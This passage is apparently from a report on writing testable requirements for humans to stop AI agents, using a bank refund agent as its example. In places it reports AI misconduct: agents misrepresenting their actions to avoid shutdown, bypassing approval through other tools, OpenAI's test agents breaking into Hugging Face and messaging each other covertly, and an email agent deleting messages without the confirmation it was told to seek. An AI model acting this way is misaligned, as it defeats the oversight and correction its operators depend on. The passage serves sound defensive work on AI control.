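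For PE-10, an assessor can examine the floor plan and the switch, and check that the equipment on the circuit matches the plan. She can ask the staff where the switch is and who has authority to use it. Testing the switch is harder because pressing it turns off the data centre. She might accept a test on one isolated circuit or the record of a test from a planned shutdown, or she might skip the test. Skipping it carries fairly little risk, since people understand electrical switches well and can trace the wiring.

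The same methods apply to a software stop, with different material:

- She examines the security plan, the permissions of the people who can issue the stop, the configuration of the scheduler, and the logs of earlier stops.
- She interviews the people on duty at night as well as the manager who owns the agent. A useful question is what they would do if the agent started sending refunds to the wrong customers at three in the morning.
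- She tests the stop by starting a real task with test data, halting the agent partway, and checking each tool, sub-agent and queued job.

The bank can test the stop on a copy of the system without interrupting its customers, so it has much less excuse for skipping the test than it would with a power switch. Skipping it is also riskier, because nobody can tell from a configuration file whether every tool will respond to the stop, particularly when some tools belong to suppliers.

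An agent's own records are weak evidence that it has stopped. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners report that some AI systems have given false information about what they were doing, and that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down. They also warn that tools may operate outside the area an organisation monitors. An agent's log could therefore end at the moment of the stop while a tool it had called was still copying files. The agencies recommend running agents where they can't write to the logs, and using several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs. To check that a stop worked, the assessor should look at the payment service's records to see when the last refund went out.

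The agencies also recommend regularly assessing whether an agent can bypass its safeguards, including human approval. An assessor who only checks that the approval screen appears would miss an agent that gets the same result through a tool that doesn't need approval. She could instead give a test agent a task it can't complete without a forbidden action and watch what it does.

### The control overlays NIST is writing

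NIST's control overlays should eventually help companies with this adapting. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay can select and adapt controls, add guidance for a technology, and set parameter values.

Of the five proposed use cases, one covers a single agent and another covers several agents that work together. DHInsights, a trade publication, gives company copilots and coding assistants as examples of the first, and describes the second as still early in adoption. NIST writes in its summaries of both that the systems operate with limited supervision, but doesn't mention there how a person would stop them.

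The agent overlay comes last in the planned order. In an annotated outline for a workshop in January, NIST (2026) proposed five reports:

1. NISTIR 8605, an overview of the method.
2. NISTIR 8605A, on predictive AI, such as a system that forecasts when a machine will need repair.
3. NISTIR 8605B, on generative AI.
4. NISTIR 8605C, for AI developers.
5. NISTIR 8605D, on single-agent and multi-agent systems.

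NIST planned to release drafts of the first two overlays by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in June, and the others through 2026 and 2027. It hoped to finalise the whole series in 2027 if it had the resources. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), was last updated on 20 October. It lists only a concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline, and still describes the use cases as "proposed". NIST therefore appears to be behind schedule, and companies have no published draft of an agent overlay to cite.

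The project also draws on work by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose draft AI 800-1 covers managing the misuse of powerful models. NIST plans to use the draft in the overlay for AI developers, so it is unlikely to settle how customers stop an agent they use.

The January outline suggests what an agent overlay might look like. NIST assumes that the organisation already has the moderate baseline in place and adds only what the AI system needs. For each control, the overlay would give the stage of the AI's life cycle to which it applies, the changes to the control's text, and the attacks it addresses. The sample entry for AC-6, on least privilege, extends the control to "non-human identities", including AI agents, and suggests that systems not share identities. A similar note would be useful for AC-2, which has an enhancement on disabling the accounts of high-risk individuals.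 An agent isn't an individual, so an overlay could state that the rule covers agents too.

Notes like these may not be enough to cover stopping an agent. NIST adds explanatory discussion to all eleven sample controls in the outline and proposes a parameter value for one, but doesn't change the wording of any. If it treated PE-10 the same way, the control would still describe a power switch, with a paragraph about AI underneath. A software stop would need different wording or a new control. NIST has left room for this by asking reviewers about gaps, including controls missing from SP 800-53.

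NIST's way of selecting controls could also miss those that let a person stop an agent. NIST starts with its own list of attacks on AI systems and looks for controls that counter them. An agent that moves a database on its own initiative isn't under attack, so this method might never lead to a control for halting it. NIST doesn't apply the method rigidly, though. Its sample entry for SC-5(3), on denial of service, includes a model that overloads its own system through uncontrolled updates, with no attacker involved. The additional controls it proposes for predictive AI include SI-17, on fail-safe procedures, but not PE-10. NIST may be assuming that organisations already have PE-10, because it is in the moderate baseline.

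Organisations and groups with a common interest can also write overlays, so a group of banks does not have to wait for NISTIR 8605D. If the banks wrote a shared overlay with one software stop and agreed parameters, a supplier could build to it once instead of negotiating with each bank. The banks would probably have to revise their overlay when NIST publishes its own.

### What security agencies and ETSI ask for

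The joint guidance on agents is the closest thing to an official statement that a person should be able to interrupt an agent. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced it on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It mainly covers agents built on large language models.

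The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise developers to build in human control points throughout an agent's work. Their examples are monitoring and interrupting the agent during a task, requiring approval for decisions, and auditing and reversing its actions afterwards. Unlike the advice in the NIST AI profile, this advice isn't limited to agents that defend a network, so it covers the refund agent.

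They are more detailed about approval. Agents should not carry out high-impact actions without a person's prior consent, and the designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need it. The examples include system resets, deleting critical records and sending data out of the network (network egress). The last would have applied to the agent with the full disk, because it involved copying the customer database to cloud storage.

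By comparison, the agencies say little about interruption. They don't specify how quickly an agent should halt, what state it should leave behind, or who should be able to halt it. They recommend developing and testing procedures to contain an agent after a compromise, which again suggests they have an attack in mind. Some of their other measures work without a person, such as monitoring that pauses an agent when it behaves unusually, or rules that automatically restrict its permissions.

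The agencies present all of this as "recommended best practices", so an organisation that ignores it breaks no rule. They use stronger language in their conclusion, where they call human oversight and strong governance "essential prerequisites" rather than optional safeguards. A buyer could quote that sentence to a reluctant supplier, but the advice is still voluntary.

The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which rules out many of the cases where being able to stop an agent matters most. A company that followed this strictly might not let an agent issue refunds. This is the safest course while methods for stopping agents are immature, but companies that already have agents handling money or customer data are unlikely to withdraw them all. They can still follow the agencies' advice on approval and interruption for the agents they keep.

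The agencies recommend managing AI security within an organisation's existing cybersecurity framework. NIST takes much the same view, and describes the SP 800-53 controls as a common foundation for managing AI risk with methods similar to those for other software. But the agencies also say that governance designed for people doesn't always carry over to autonomous agents. Both points seem right for stopping an agent. Companies can reuse their account controls and incident teams, but without changes the controls provide only a power switch and a rule about high-risk individuals.

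The European standards body ETSI has taken the more formal step of publishing a European Standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223. An earlier technical specification covers the same subject and has nearly the same number. UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI* reports that it has 13 core principles and 72 more detailed ones, across five phases from design to end of life. One core principle is to enable human responsibility for AI systems.

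A person can be responsible for an agent without having the power to stop it, as with GV.RR-02 in the NIST AI profile. A buyer who wants an agent that people can interrupt should therefore make that a requirement in the contract, rather than rely on a supplier's general claim to follow the ETSI principles or the agencies' guidance. The buyer should also ask which provision the supplier believes covers stopping the agent.

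## Writing a stop requirement that can be tested

Suppose the bank's contract for its refund agent includes the sentence "humans can override the agent". The supplier provides a pause button, but when an employee presses it, refunds continue for another hour. The supplier can still argue that it kept to the contract, because the sentence sets no limit on refunds after an override.

A requirement is testable only if an agent could fail it. The bank can write one by answering seven questions:

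1. What has to stop?
2. Who may stop it?
3. What does that person do to stop it?
4. How quickly must it stop?
5. What safe state must it leave?
6. Who may restart it, and on what evidence?
7. What must the stop not depend on?

The questions combine rules from machine safety, where engineers already specify stop buttons precisely, with ideas from a newer specification on controlling AI systems.

### What a machine's emergency stop has to do

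ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), is the main standard for emergency stops on machines. It says a single human action must be enough to trigger the stop. The stop must be available at all times and override everything else the machine does, without impairing other protection such as fire suppression. Once triggered, it must stay in force until a person deliberately resets it, and start commands must have no effect until then. The reset itself must not start the machine.

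An inspector can test each of these rules on a real machine. She presses the button and checks whether the dangerous movement ends without further action. She then sends a start command and releases the button, checking after each step that nothing moves.

The same checks apply to the refund agent. If an employee has to open a ticket, wait for a manager and log in to three consoles, the stop takes more than one action. If the scheduler starts the agent again the next morning, a start command has worked during a stop. If resetting the stop releases all the waiting refunds, the reset has restarted the agent's work.

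ISO also requires a design that lets people press the stop button without first considering the consequences. The designer considers them beforehand and makes the stop itself safe. An employee who fears that stopping the agent will lose a day's refunds is likely to hesitate, so a poor safe state can delay the stop.

An emergency stop normally covers the whole machine. ISO calls this coverage the span of control and allows a smaller span when, for example, stopping all the linked machinery would create new hazards. People must then be able to see at the button what it covers. Companies using AI agents can also choose how much a stop covers. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt one request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

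A company without a narrow stop may have to shut off far more than it needs to. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

ISO's emergency-stop standard excludes machines on which a stop would not reduce the risk. The same is true of some agent tasks, such as deleting a database in one action, which need prior approval or a ban instead. ISO also treats the emergency stop as an addition to other safeguards, not a substitute for them.

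### Stop categories and half-finished work

Machines can come to rest in different ways, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sorts into stop categories in its standard IEC 60204-1. A robot maker's summary, Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, describes them as follows:

- Category 0 removes the power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the robot to an orderly halt and then removes the power.
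- Category 2 halts the robot but leaves the power on.

Designers choose a stop category based on a risk assessment and what the machine has to do, according to the equipment maker Schneider Electric. They can't choose category 2 for an emergency, though. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, restricts it to changes of operating mode.

Killing an agent's process resembles a category 0 stop. Letting the agent finish or reverse its current step and then withdrawing its access resembles category 1, and pausing it with its process and credentials in place resembles category 2. A supplier's pause button may therefore be a kind of stop that machine builders are not allowed to use when there is danger.

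The comparison fails because stopping an agent may not leave a safe state. A saw without power is usually harmless once the blade has stopped turning. But suppose the refund agent sends a customer £80 through the payment service, and an employee kills the process before the agent records the payment. The customer has the money, but the bank's ledger still shows the refund as unpaid, so somebody pays it again the next day.

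Databases avoid part of this problem with transactions, in which either every step takes effect or none does. But a single transaction rarely covers both the bank's ledger and another company's payment service. The bank can instead give each refund a unique number, record it before sending the payment, and have the payment service reject any number it has already processed. An interrupted refund is then safe to check and retry.

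Category 1 is usually the better model for an agent that handles transactions. It needs a deadline, such as ten seconds, after which the bank kills the process anyway. Some access also has to remain, because cancelling a pending refund requires working credentials. Machine designers have the same difficulty, and ISO notes that magnetic chucks, which hold a workpiece in place, and brakes may have to keep running during an emergency stop. The bank could leave the clean-up to a small separate program, with its own account, that can look up and cancel refunds but can't issue them.

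Perez compares agents with other systems that people have to stop. An escalator is generally safe to stop at once. An abrupt halt at a chemical plant can cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent, so they shut the plant down in a set order. On a railway, stopping one train affects the others. The refund agent is more like the plant and the railway than the escalator.

### Handing control to a person

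Once the agent has stopped, somebody has to take charge of its unfinished work. The technical specification *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024) provides terms for this handover. A control point is a part of a system's interface where somebody can apply a control, such as a switch or a software function. A controller takes over a set of control points (engagement) and later releases them (disengagement).

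An employee can take control of the refund agent without yet stopping anything, and she can stop the agent without gaining control of the refunds it has started. The bank's requirement should list the control points that pass to her, such as the agent's process, the refund queue and the power to cancel pending payments. The agent must not be able to use these control points while she holds them, or both might pay the same refund.

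ISO/IEC's definition of a controller includes software as well as people, so a supplier could follow the specification with an automatic supervisor and no human override. The bank's requirement therefore has to say that a person can issue the stop.

ISO/IEC sets two conditions for controllability. The system must be able to show its state to the controller, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A stop button only lets the controller give instructions. If the employee can't see which refunds are pending, she can stop the agent but can't safely take over.

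A safe state must not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and ISO/IEC counts uncertain states as unsafe. A refund whose status nobody knows is therefore not in a safe state, even if it later turns out to be correct. Being in a safe state is also different from working properly. In ISO/IEC's example, an AI component wrongly blocks a loan, so the system has failed at its task but hasn't become unsafe. Conversely, the agent that copied a customer database to cloud storage worked as designed but still put the data at risk.

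ISO/IEC also recommends that a system's states be observable, be reached through defined operations, and last long enough to test. For the refund agent, "stopped" should therefore be a status that the system reports and an assessor can verify, because a quiet screen doesn't prove that the agent has stopped. ISO/IEC warns that some side effects are irreversible, so the requirement should list what a stop will not undo, such as money that has already reached a customer.

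### Following a stop through an agent system

Axios notes that advanced AI systems run across several computers, so unplugging one would not stop them. Even a fairly simple agent has several layers. In a model session, the model generates the next step. An orchestrating program, or harness, passes information to the model and carries out its tool calls. The table shows what could survive in the bank's system if somebody halted only one layer.

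| Only this layer halts | What ends | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Model session | New steps from this session | Tools already running, queued refunds, and a new session if the program retries |
| Orchestrating program | New tool calls from this run | Processes it started on other machines, and a restart by the scheduler |
| Credentials | New logins and new access tokens | An access token already issued, until it expires |
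| Payment tool | Refunds through that tool | Other tools that can also move money |
| Queued jobs | Refunds waiting in the queue | New jobs, which the agent continues to add |
| Sub-agents | The work the agent has delegated | The main agent, which can create new sub-agents |
| Outside payment service | Payments | Everything else, such as emails promising customers their money |

An access token is a temporary pass that a program presents with each request. Suppose the payment service issues one at 14:00 that is valid for an hour, and an administrator disables the agent's account at 14:12. If the service checks only the token, the agent can go on issuing refunds until 15:00, which at two a minute would be 96 more refunds. The bank would need either to check the agent's permission at every payment or to use tokens that last no longer than the delay it can tolerate.

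A less obvious weakness of halting the orchestrating program is that it can report that it has stopped while a tool is still working. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested for this in six widely used open-source agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The tests used small programs without any AI model and logged exactly when each action took effect. In every framework, at least one setup allowed an action to take effect after the caller had seen the cancellation. For example, tools running on a separate thread often continued because the cancellation didn't reach them.

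Approval had a similar gap in all five frameworks that can ask for it before an action, because the request paused its own branch while a parallel branch continued. Khan ran 1,000 random workflows on LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled for the same step as the approval request took effect before anyone answered, while none of the 694 scheduled for later did. If the refund is in the parallel branch, rejecting the request can't prevent it.

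Khan is an independent researcher who also offers a tool to close these gaps, and he did not measure how often they cause harm in practice. On more realistic customer-service tasks, models tended to make changes one at a time, so the approval gap rarely mattered. The cancellation result is more worrying for a stop requirement because one slow tool is enough to cause the failure. A contract could use Khan's definition of a proper cancellation, which is easy to test: once the caller sees the stop, no further effect of the run occurs. It could also use his definition of a completed action, which counts an action as done when the tool can no longer take it back, for example when the payment request goes out.

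*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes two ways a harness can check for a stop. Checking once per step takes little computation, but a tool can still start after the stop. Checking before every tool start and every request to the model prevents this. The recommended rule is that no tool or model request may begin after the harness has accepted a stop. Open approval requests should also close, so that nobody can approve a refund for an agent that has already stopped. Even killing the program can fail if the timing is bad. In one case, a run that ended during start-up left behind its running command and the lock that reserves a resource for it.

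The best place to begin stopping the refund agent is the payment tool, because it is the last point the bank controls before money leaves. Once the bank has closed the tool, it can halt the main agent and its sub-agents, clear the queue, and withdraw the agents' credentials. The order matters less if a single command does everything, but closing the payment tool should not depend on the other steps finishing first.

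Perez's research also suggests that technical capacity is usually the weak point for agents. He had two language models code about 1,400 incidents of harm from AI and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80 per cent of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but absent, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means for one, while for harms such as deepfakes and fraud, legal authority was mostly missing. Language models made these judgements, and only about reported incidents, so the exact share matters less than the difference between the two groups.

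### What the stop must not depend on

The stop should work without the agent's cooperation. If the only way to stop an agent is to type "stop" into its chat, the model has to interpret the message correctly and act on it. Perez reviews theoretical work and experiments in which capable systems avoid or resist a shutdown, and concludes that regulation should rely on outside layers that don't need the agent to comply. ISO/IEC similarly describes a controllable AI system as two systems, one that does the work and another that controls the first.

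Ordinary faults can also block a stop. ISO/IEC uses the term "out of control state" for an unsafe state in which a system can't receive or carry out instructions, and lists communication failures and limited resources among the causes. If the stop command joins the same queue as the refunds, it waits behind them. If the employee logs in through a service that the agent has overloaded, she can't reach the button. The bank should list the faults under which the stop has to work and test it under each one.

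MuleSoft halts the agent and also blocks the credentials it needs. The company claims that the kill order holds "even if the agent tries to evade it". The design is sensible, but Axios doesn't report any test of the claim, so a buyer should ask for one.

### Restarting the agent

Rules on stopping AI tend to lack detail on restarting it. Perez examined 40 laws, frameworks and other instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

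*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a rule for agents that halt themselves when their behaviour drifts from an approved baseline. If the drift soon falls below a threshold, the agent may recover by itself. If the drift persists, only an authority outside the running system may clear the halt, and the system may never change its own baseline to clear it. A stop by a person should always be treated like persistent drift, because the agent can't determine why the person stopped it.

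The person who authorises the restart needs evidence that the cause of the stop is gone. Anthropic brought its two models back in stages, after training a filter that blocked the method of bypassing their safeguards that the government had objected to. For the refund agent, the evidence could be a list of unfinished refunds, an explanation of the fault, and a successful trial on test data.

Restarting can also repeat work. In both versions of LangGraph that Khan tested, resuming after an approval reran the interrupted step from the beginning, so any action before the approval request happened twice. A refund issued before the request would go out twice unless the payment service rejected duplicates. The record that the model receives can also be wrong. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a case in which a stop closed an approval request and the harness then reported to the model that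 a person had denied it. After a restart, the agent might refuse a customer a refund that nobody had rejected. Starting a new run from a list that a person has checked is usually safer than resuming the old one.

### Counting the actions before a halt

A time limit such as "within ten seconds" is useful only if the bank knows how much the agent can do before the stop takes effect. The delay has three parts: the time to notice a fault (detection), the time for a person to decide to stop (decision), and the time for the stop to reach every part of the system (propagation). The number of actions is then:

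**actions before the halt = rate × (detection + decision + propagation time) + actions already queued**

Suppose the refund agent is working through a backlog at 2 refunds a second when it starts choosing the wrong customers. Monitoring takes 60 seconds to raise an alert, an employee takes 90 seconds to decide to stop the agent, and the stop takes 10 seconds to reach every layer. Another 20 refunds are in a queue that the stop doesn't cancel. In total, 2 × 160 + 20, or 340, refunds go to the wrong customers.

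If the bank can tolerate only 50 refunds, the queue uses up 20 and leaves 30. At 2 refunds a second, the three times can total at most 15 seconds. If they still total 160 seconds, the rate has to fall to about 0.19 refunds a second, or roughly one every five seconds.

| Change | Rate per second | Total time | Queued | Refunds before the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 160 s | 20 | 340 |
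| Faster detection, decision and stop | 2 | 15 s | 20 | 50 |
| Slower agent | about 0.19 | 160 s | 20 | 50 |
| Slower agent, and the stop cancels the queue | 0.3 | 160 s | 0 | 48 |

Fifteen seconds is a demanding target for noticing a fault, deciding to stop the agent and stopping it, though how fast people can act is a separate question. Cancelling the queue and slowing the agent to 0.3 refunds a second looks more practical, although it reduces capacity from 7,200 refunds an hour to 1,080. Perez describes the same trade-off on railways, where no rule can shorten the time a train needs to brake, but a speed limit can leave enough time for it.

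A faster stop from the supplier may achieve little. In the formula, cutting propagation from 10 seconds to 1 lowers the total only from 340 to 322. The supplier often controls only that part of the delay, while the bank is responsible for watching the agent and deciding whether to stop it. The contract should therefore set the supplier a limit for propagation, and the bank needs its own limit for the whole delay.

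This simple model assumes a steady rate and counts every refund as equally harmful. Sub-agents can break the first assumption. If the agent creates four that each work as fast as it does, the rate rises to 10 a second and the total to 1,620. The bank should use the highest rate the system permits and the slowest times it expects, since averages would hide the worst cases.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has published comparable times for monitoring its own models. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The activity could therefore continue for an hour after it is detected, and in that time the refund agent in the example would issue 7,200 refunds.

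An hour may be enough for faults that develop more slowly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI's rule also usefully requires staff to pause the activity if they are still unsure after 30 minutes.

### False and malicious stops

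Anyone who can stop the agent can also stop it by mistake or to cause harm. An attacker might find it easier to trigger the stop than to break into the payment system. Perez notes the same weakness in escalators, where anyone present may press the button and an unnecessary stop can itself injure riders. A false stop mainly threatens availability, which is part of cybersecurity, so the bank should include it in the same risk assessment.

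Automatic stops can add to the problem. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI Astra* reports that the safeguards on one of OpenAI's models will also flag ordinary work, so harmless tasks may slow down, pause or stop. The bank can estimate the disruption in advance. If false alarms halt the refund agent three times a month and each restart takes 40 minutes, customers lose two hours of service a month. That is probably acceptable if each genuine stop prevents hundreds of wrong refunds. Losing the bank's network agent for the same two hours could do far more harm.

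Extra confirmations would also slow down genuine stops, so it is generally better to keep the stop easy to use, limit the harm from misuse, and make misuse easy to detect. Any trained employee on duty could stop the refund agent, but only a few people could restart it. The system would record who issued each stop and alert the agent's owner at once.

The stop command should also come through a separate channel that verifies who sent it. If the agent accepted stop commands in the text it reads, a customer could halt it by writing one into a refund request.

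### A requirement for the refund agent

With these choices, the bank could replace "humans can override the agent" with the following requirement, which uses the version of the example where the agent issues at most 0.3 refunds a second.

| Part | Requirement | The agent fails if |
|---|---|---|
| What has to stop | The model session, orchestrating program, tools, queued refunds and sub-agents | Any of them continues to act after the time limit |
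| Who may stop it | Any trained member of the payments team on duty, without approval | An employee on the night shift can't issue the stop |
| Action | One command on a console separate from the agent | The stop needs a second step |
| Time | No refund request leaves the bank more than 10 seconds after the command | The payment service's records show a later request |
| Safe state | Every refund is complete, cancelled or on a list for a person to check | A refund is missing from the list, or a customer receives it twice |
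| Restart | The payments manager restarts the agent after checking the list and recording the cause | The scheduler, the agent or the reset restarts it |
| Independence | The stop works when the model doesn't respond, the queue is full, or the agent's account is locked | Any of these conditions blocks the stop or delays it beyond 10 seconds |

The figures are invented, and another company would need different ones. A coding agent that works on a copy of the software might need only a loose time limit, while an agent that controls machinery would need a more detailed safe state. An assessor can observe what each entry in the last column describes, though some conditions, such as a full queue, have to be set up for the test.

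### What suppliers document about stopping

Suppliers publish much less than this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 prominent agents up to 31 December 2025 and found that 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four agents that act autonomously had no documented stop option: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop all agents or withdraw the deployment.

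Browser agents can be particularly hard to interrupt. Staufer and colleagues report that once users of Browser Use or Perplexity's Comet send a request, they can't easily step in until the agent finishes.

The researchers did not test any of the agents, so an agent without a documented stop may still have one, and a documented stop may not work. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. Some products will also have changed since the end of 2025. The index is therefore good evidence of what a buyer could learn from public documents at that time, but weak evidence of how the agents behave.

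Even a positive entry may answer few of the seven questions. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the index records that the "User can pause/stop the agent at any time." This establishes who may stop the agent and that the stop should always be available, but not how quickly running commands end, what happens to half-finished changes, or whether sub-agents stop too. A buyer would have to find those details in the supplier's technical documentation or test the agent.

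## Whether a person can act in time

The requirement for the refund agent allows ten seconds after somebody issues the stop, but it doesn't limit how long the bank may take to issue it. A person first has to notice that something is happening, understand that it is wrong, decide to stop it, and reach the control. In the formula for actions before a halt, the detection time covers noticing, and the decision time has to cover the other three steps.

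### Noticing

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its accompanying technical report, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
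| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to the test, and on-call staff advise that stopping it is not required |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity causes an outage |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
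| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 23 July | Staff report that everything using the main model's family has shut down |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from that family |

OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in began and a week after it ended, too late for even an instant stop to protect Hugging Face. In the earlier bank example, an agent that nobody is watching issues 25,920 refunds a day even at the slower rate of 0.3 a second. A faster stop button therefore helps very little if detection takes days.

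Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first but could not stop the agents. It could only close the weakness they had used, remove them from its systems and replace the stolen credentials. OpenAI could have stopped the agents but didn't know they were involved. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected its data. A company whose agents can reach other organisations' systems should therefore publish a contact who answers at any hour and can order the agents stopped.

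The day of the week may also have mattered. The break-in began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face reports that the intruder moved through several of its server clusters over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

### Understanding and deciding

On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to a scan of the internal network. The responders let the test continue even after they traced the scan to it and saw that agents were using a software server to leave each other messages and reach other parts of the network.

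That advice probably looked more reasonable then than it does now. The test required agents to find and exploit security weaknesses, so a network scan was fairly close to what the staff expected. Judging an alert is hardest when an agent's normal work resembles misbehaviour. The refund agent is a milder case, because a sudden burst of refunds might come from a fault or a product recall.

Information had also not spread beyond the people who first had it. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not know about the message board that another team had seen in late May. The bank could reduce this risk with little effort by attaching an agent's earlier alerts to each new one.

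A default of stopping, such as OpenAI's current 30-minute rule for its most serious alerts, also helps. But it might not have changed the outcome on 27 June, because the responders had an explanation that seemed adequate.

### Reaching the control

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI security researcher at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to sort her email and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages without asking. She noticed, but she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. Willison (2026), a software developer who reproduced her post on his blog, describes a screenshot in which she asks the agent what it is doing while it continues to run commands. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her message saying that it stopped only when she killed all the processes on that computer.

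The Meta researcher could talk to the agent from her phone but couldn't halt it from there. This is her own account, supported by screenshots, so it is good evidence that she couldn't stop the agent and weaker evidence of the reason. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, she believes the size of her inbox triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses its earlier conversation to save space. The agent may have lost her instruction to ask first when this happened. She had already tried the agent on a small test inbox, where it did well enough to gain her trust.

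Suppose the bank sends its alert to an employee's phone at three in the morning, but the console for stopping the refund agent is in the office, half an hour's drive away. The agent would issue 540 more refunds while she drove there. Companies can avoid this problem at little cost by letting whoever receives the alert stop the agent from the same device.

### How quickly drivers take over

Research on automated cars measures take-over time, which runs from a warning or a critical event on the road until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and found an average of 2.72 seconds.

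The studies yielded 520 averages, each for one group of drivers under one set of conditions. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Individual drivers will have varied more than the averages did, and the slowest drivers are the ones who crash. The averages also left out drivers who never reacted, so the real average is probably higher. Nearly all the experiments took place in simulators.

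Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which is better evidence of cause and effect:

| Condition | Change in average take-over time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 s slower |
| More time available before the hazard | 1.35 s slower |
| Warning by sound, compared with a visual warning alone | 1.41 s faster |
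| Second take-over, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |

The results for closed eyes and for sound come from five or fewer studies each. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, also links warnings to shorter take-over times, with a reduction of about 65 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found that a warning saved 0.58 seconds on average. Warnings clearly help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

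A slower take-over can be a better one, because drivers who have more time use it, for example to check their mirrors. Some of the studies found that drivers under time pressure reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard, so take-over time doesn't measure whether the driver did the right thing.

An employee watching the refund agent is in a worse position than these drivers, who sat at the controls, usually had a warning, and could see the hazard. When the refund agent in the example runs at full speed, the bank has 15 seconds for everything. If the stop itself takes ten, five are left for the monitoring software to detect the fault and for the employee to respond. A driver would use more than half of that just to put a foot on the brake. No one can work out in the remaining two seconds whether a series of refunds is wrong, so the bank shouldn't rely on a person to stop the agent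 at that speed. The slower version leaves 150 seconds, which is plausibly enough for an employee who hears the alert and has the control in front of her.

### Approving and interrupting coding agents

Drivers in an experiment know they are being measured, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers ordinary use of its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent asks the user to approve each action, though users can switch to full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and those with about 750 used it in more than 40 per cent.

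Experienced users also interrupted more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 per cent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed.

That reading is reasonable, but most of the interruptions were not emergency stops. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32 per cent). Another 17 per cent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14 per cent because the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmful actions users missed. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need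 more correction.

The share of requests that users approve would also be useful, although a high approval rate would be as hard to interpret as a low override rate. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* attributes a figure of 93 per cent to Anthropic, but that figure is not in Anthropic's article and its definition is unclear, so it is a poor basis for a requirement.

People are unlikely to watch long runs continuously. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Complex tasks, which are harder to check, seem to get less supervision than simple ones. Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built, and a person appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the Claude model that classified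 the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

All of this evidence comes from one company's products, and mostly from software engineering, where people can test the output before using it. A bank employee can't test whether a refund is correct by running it.

### Green's objection and the replies to it

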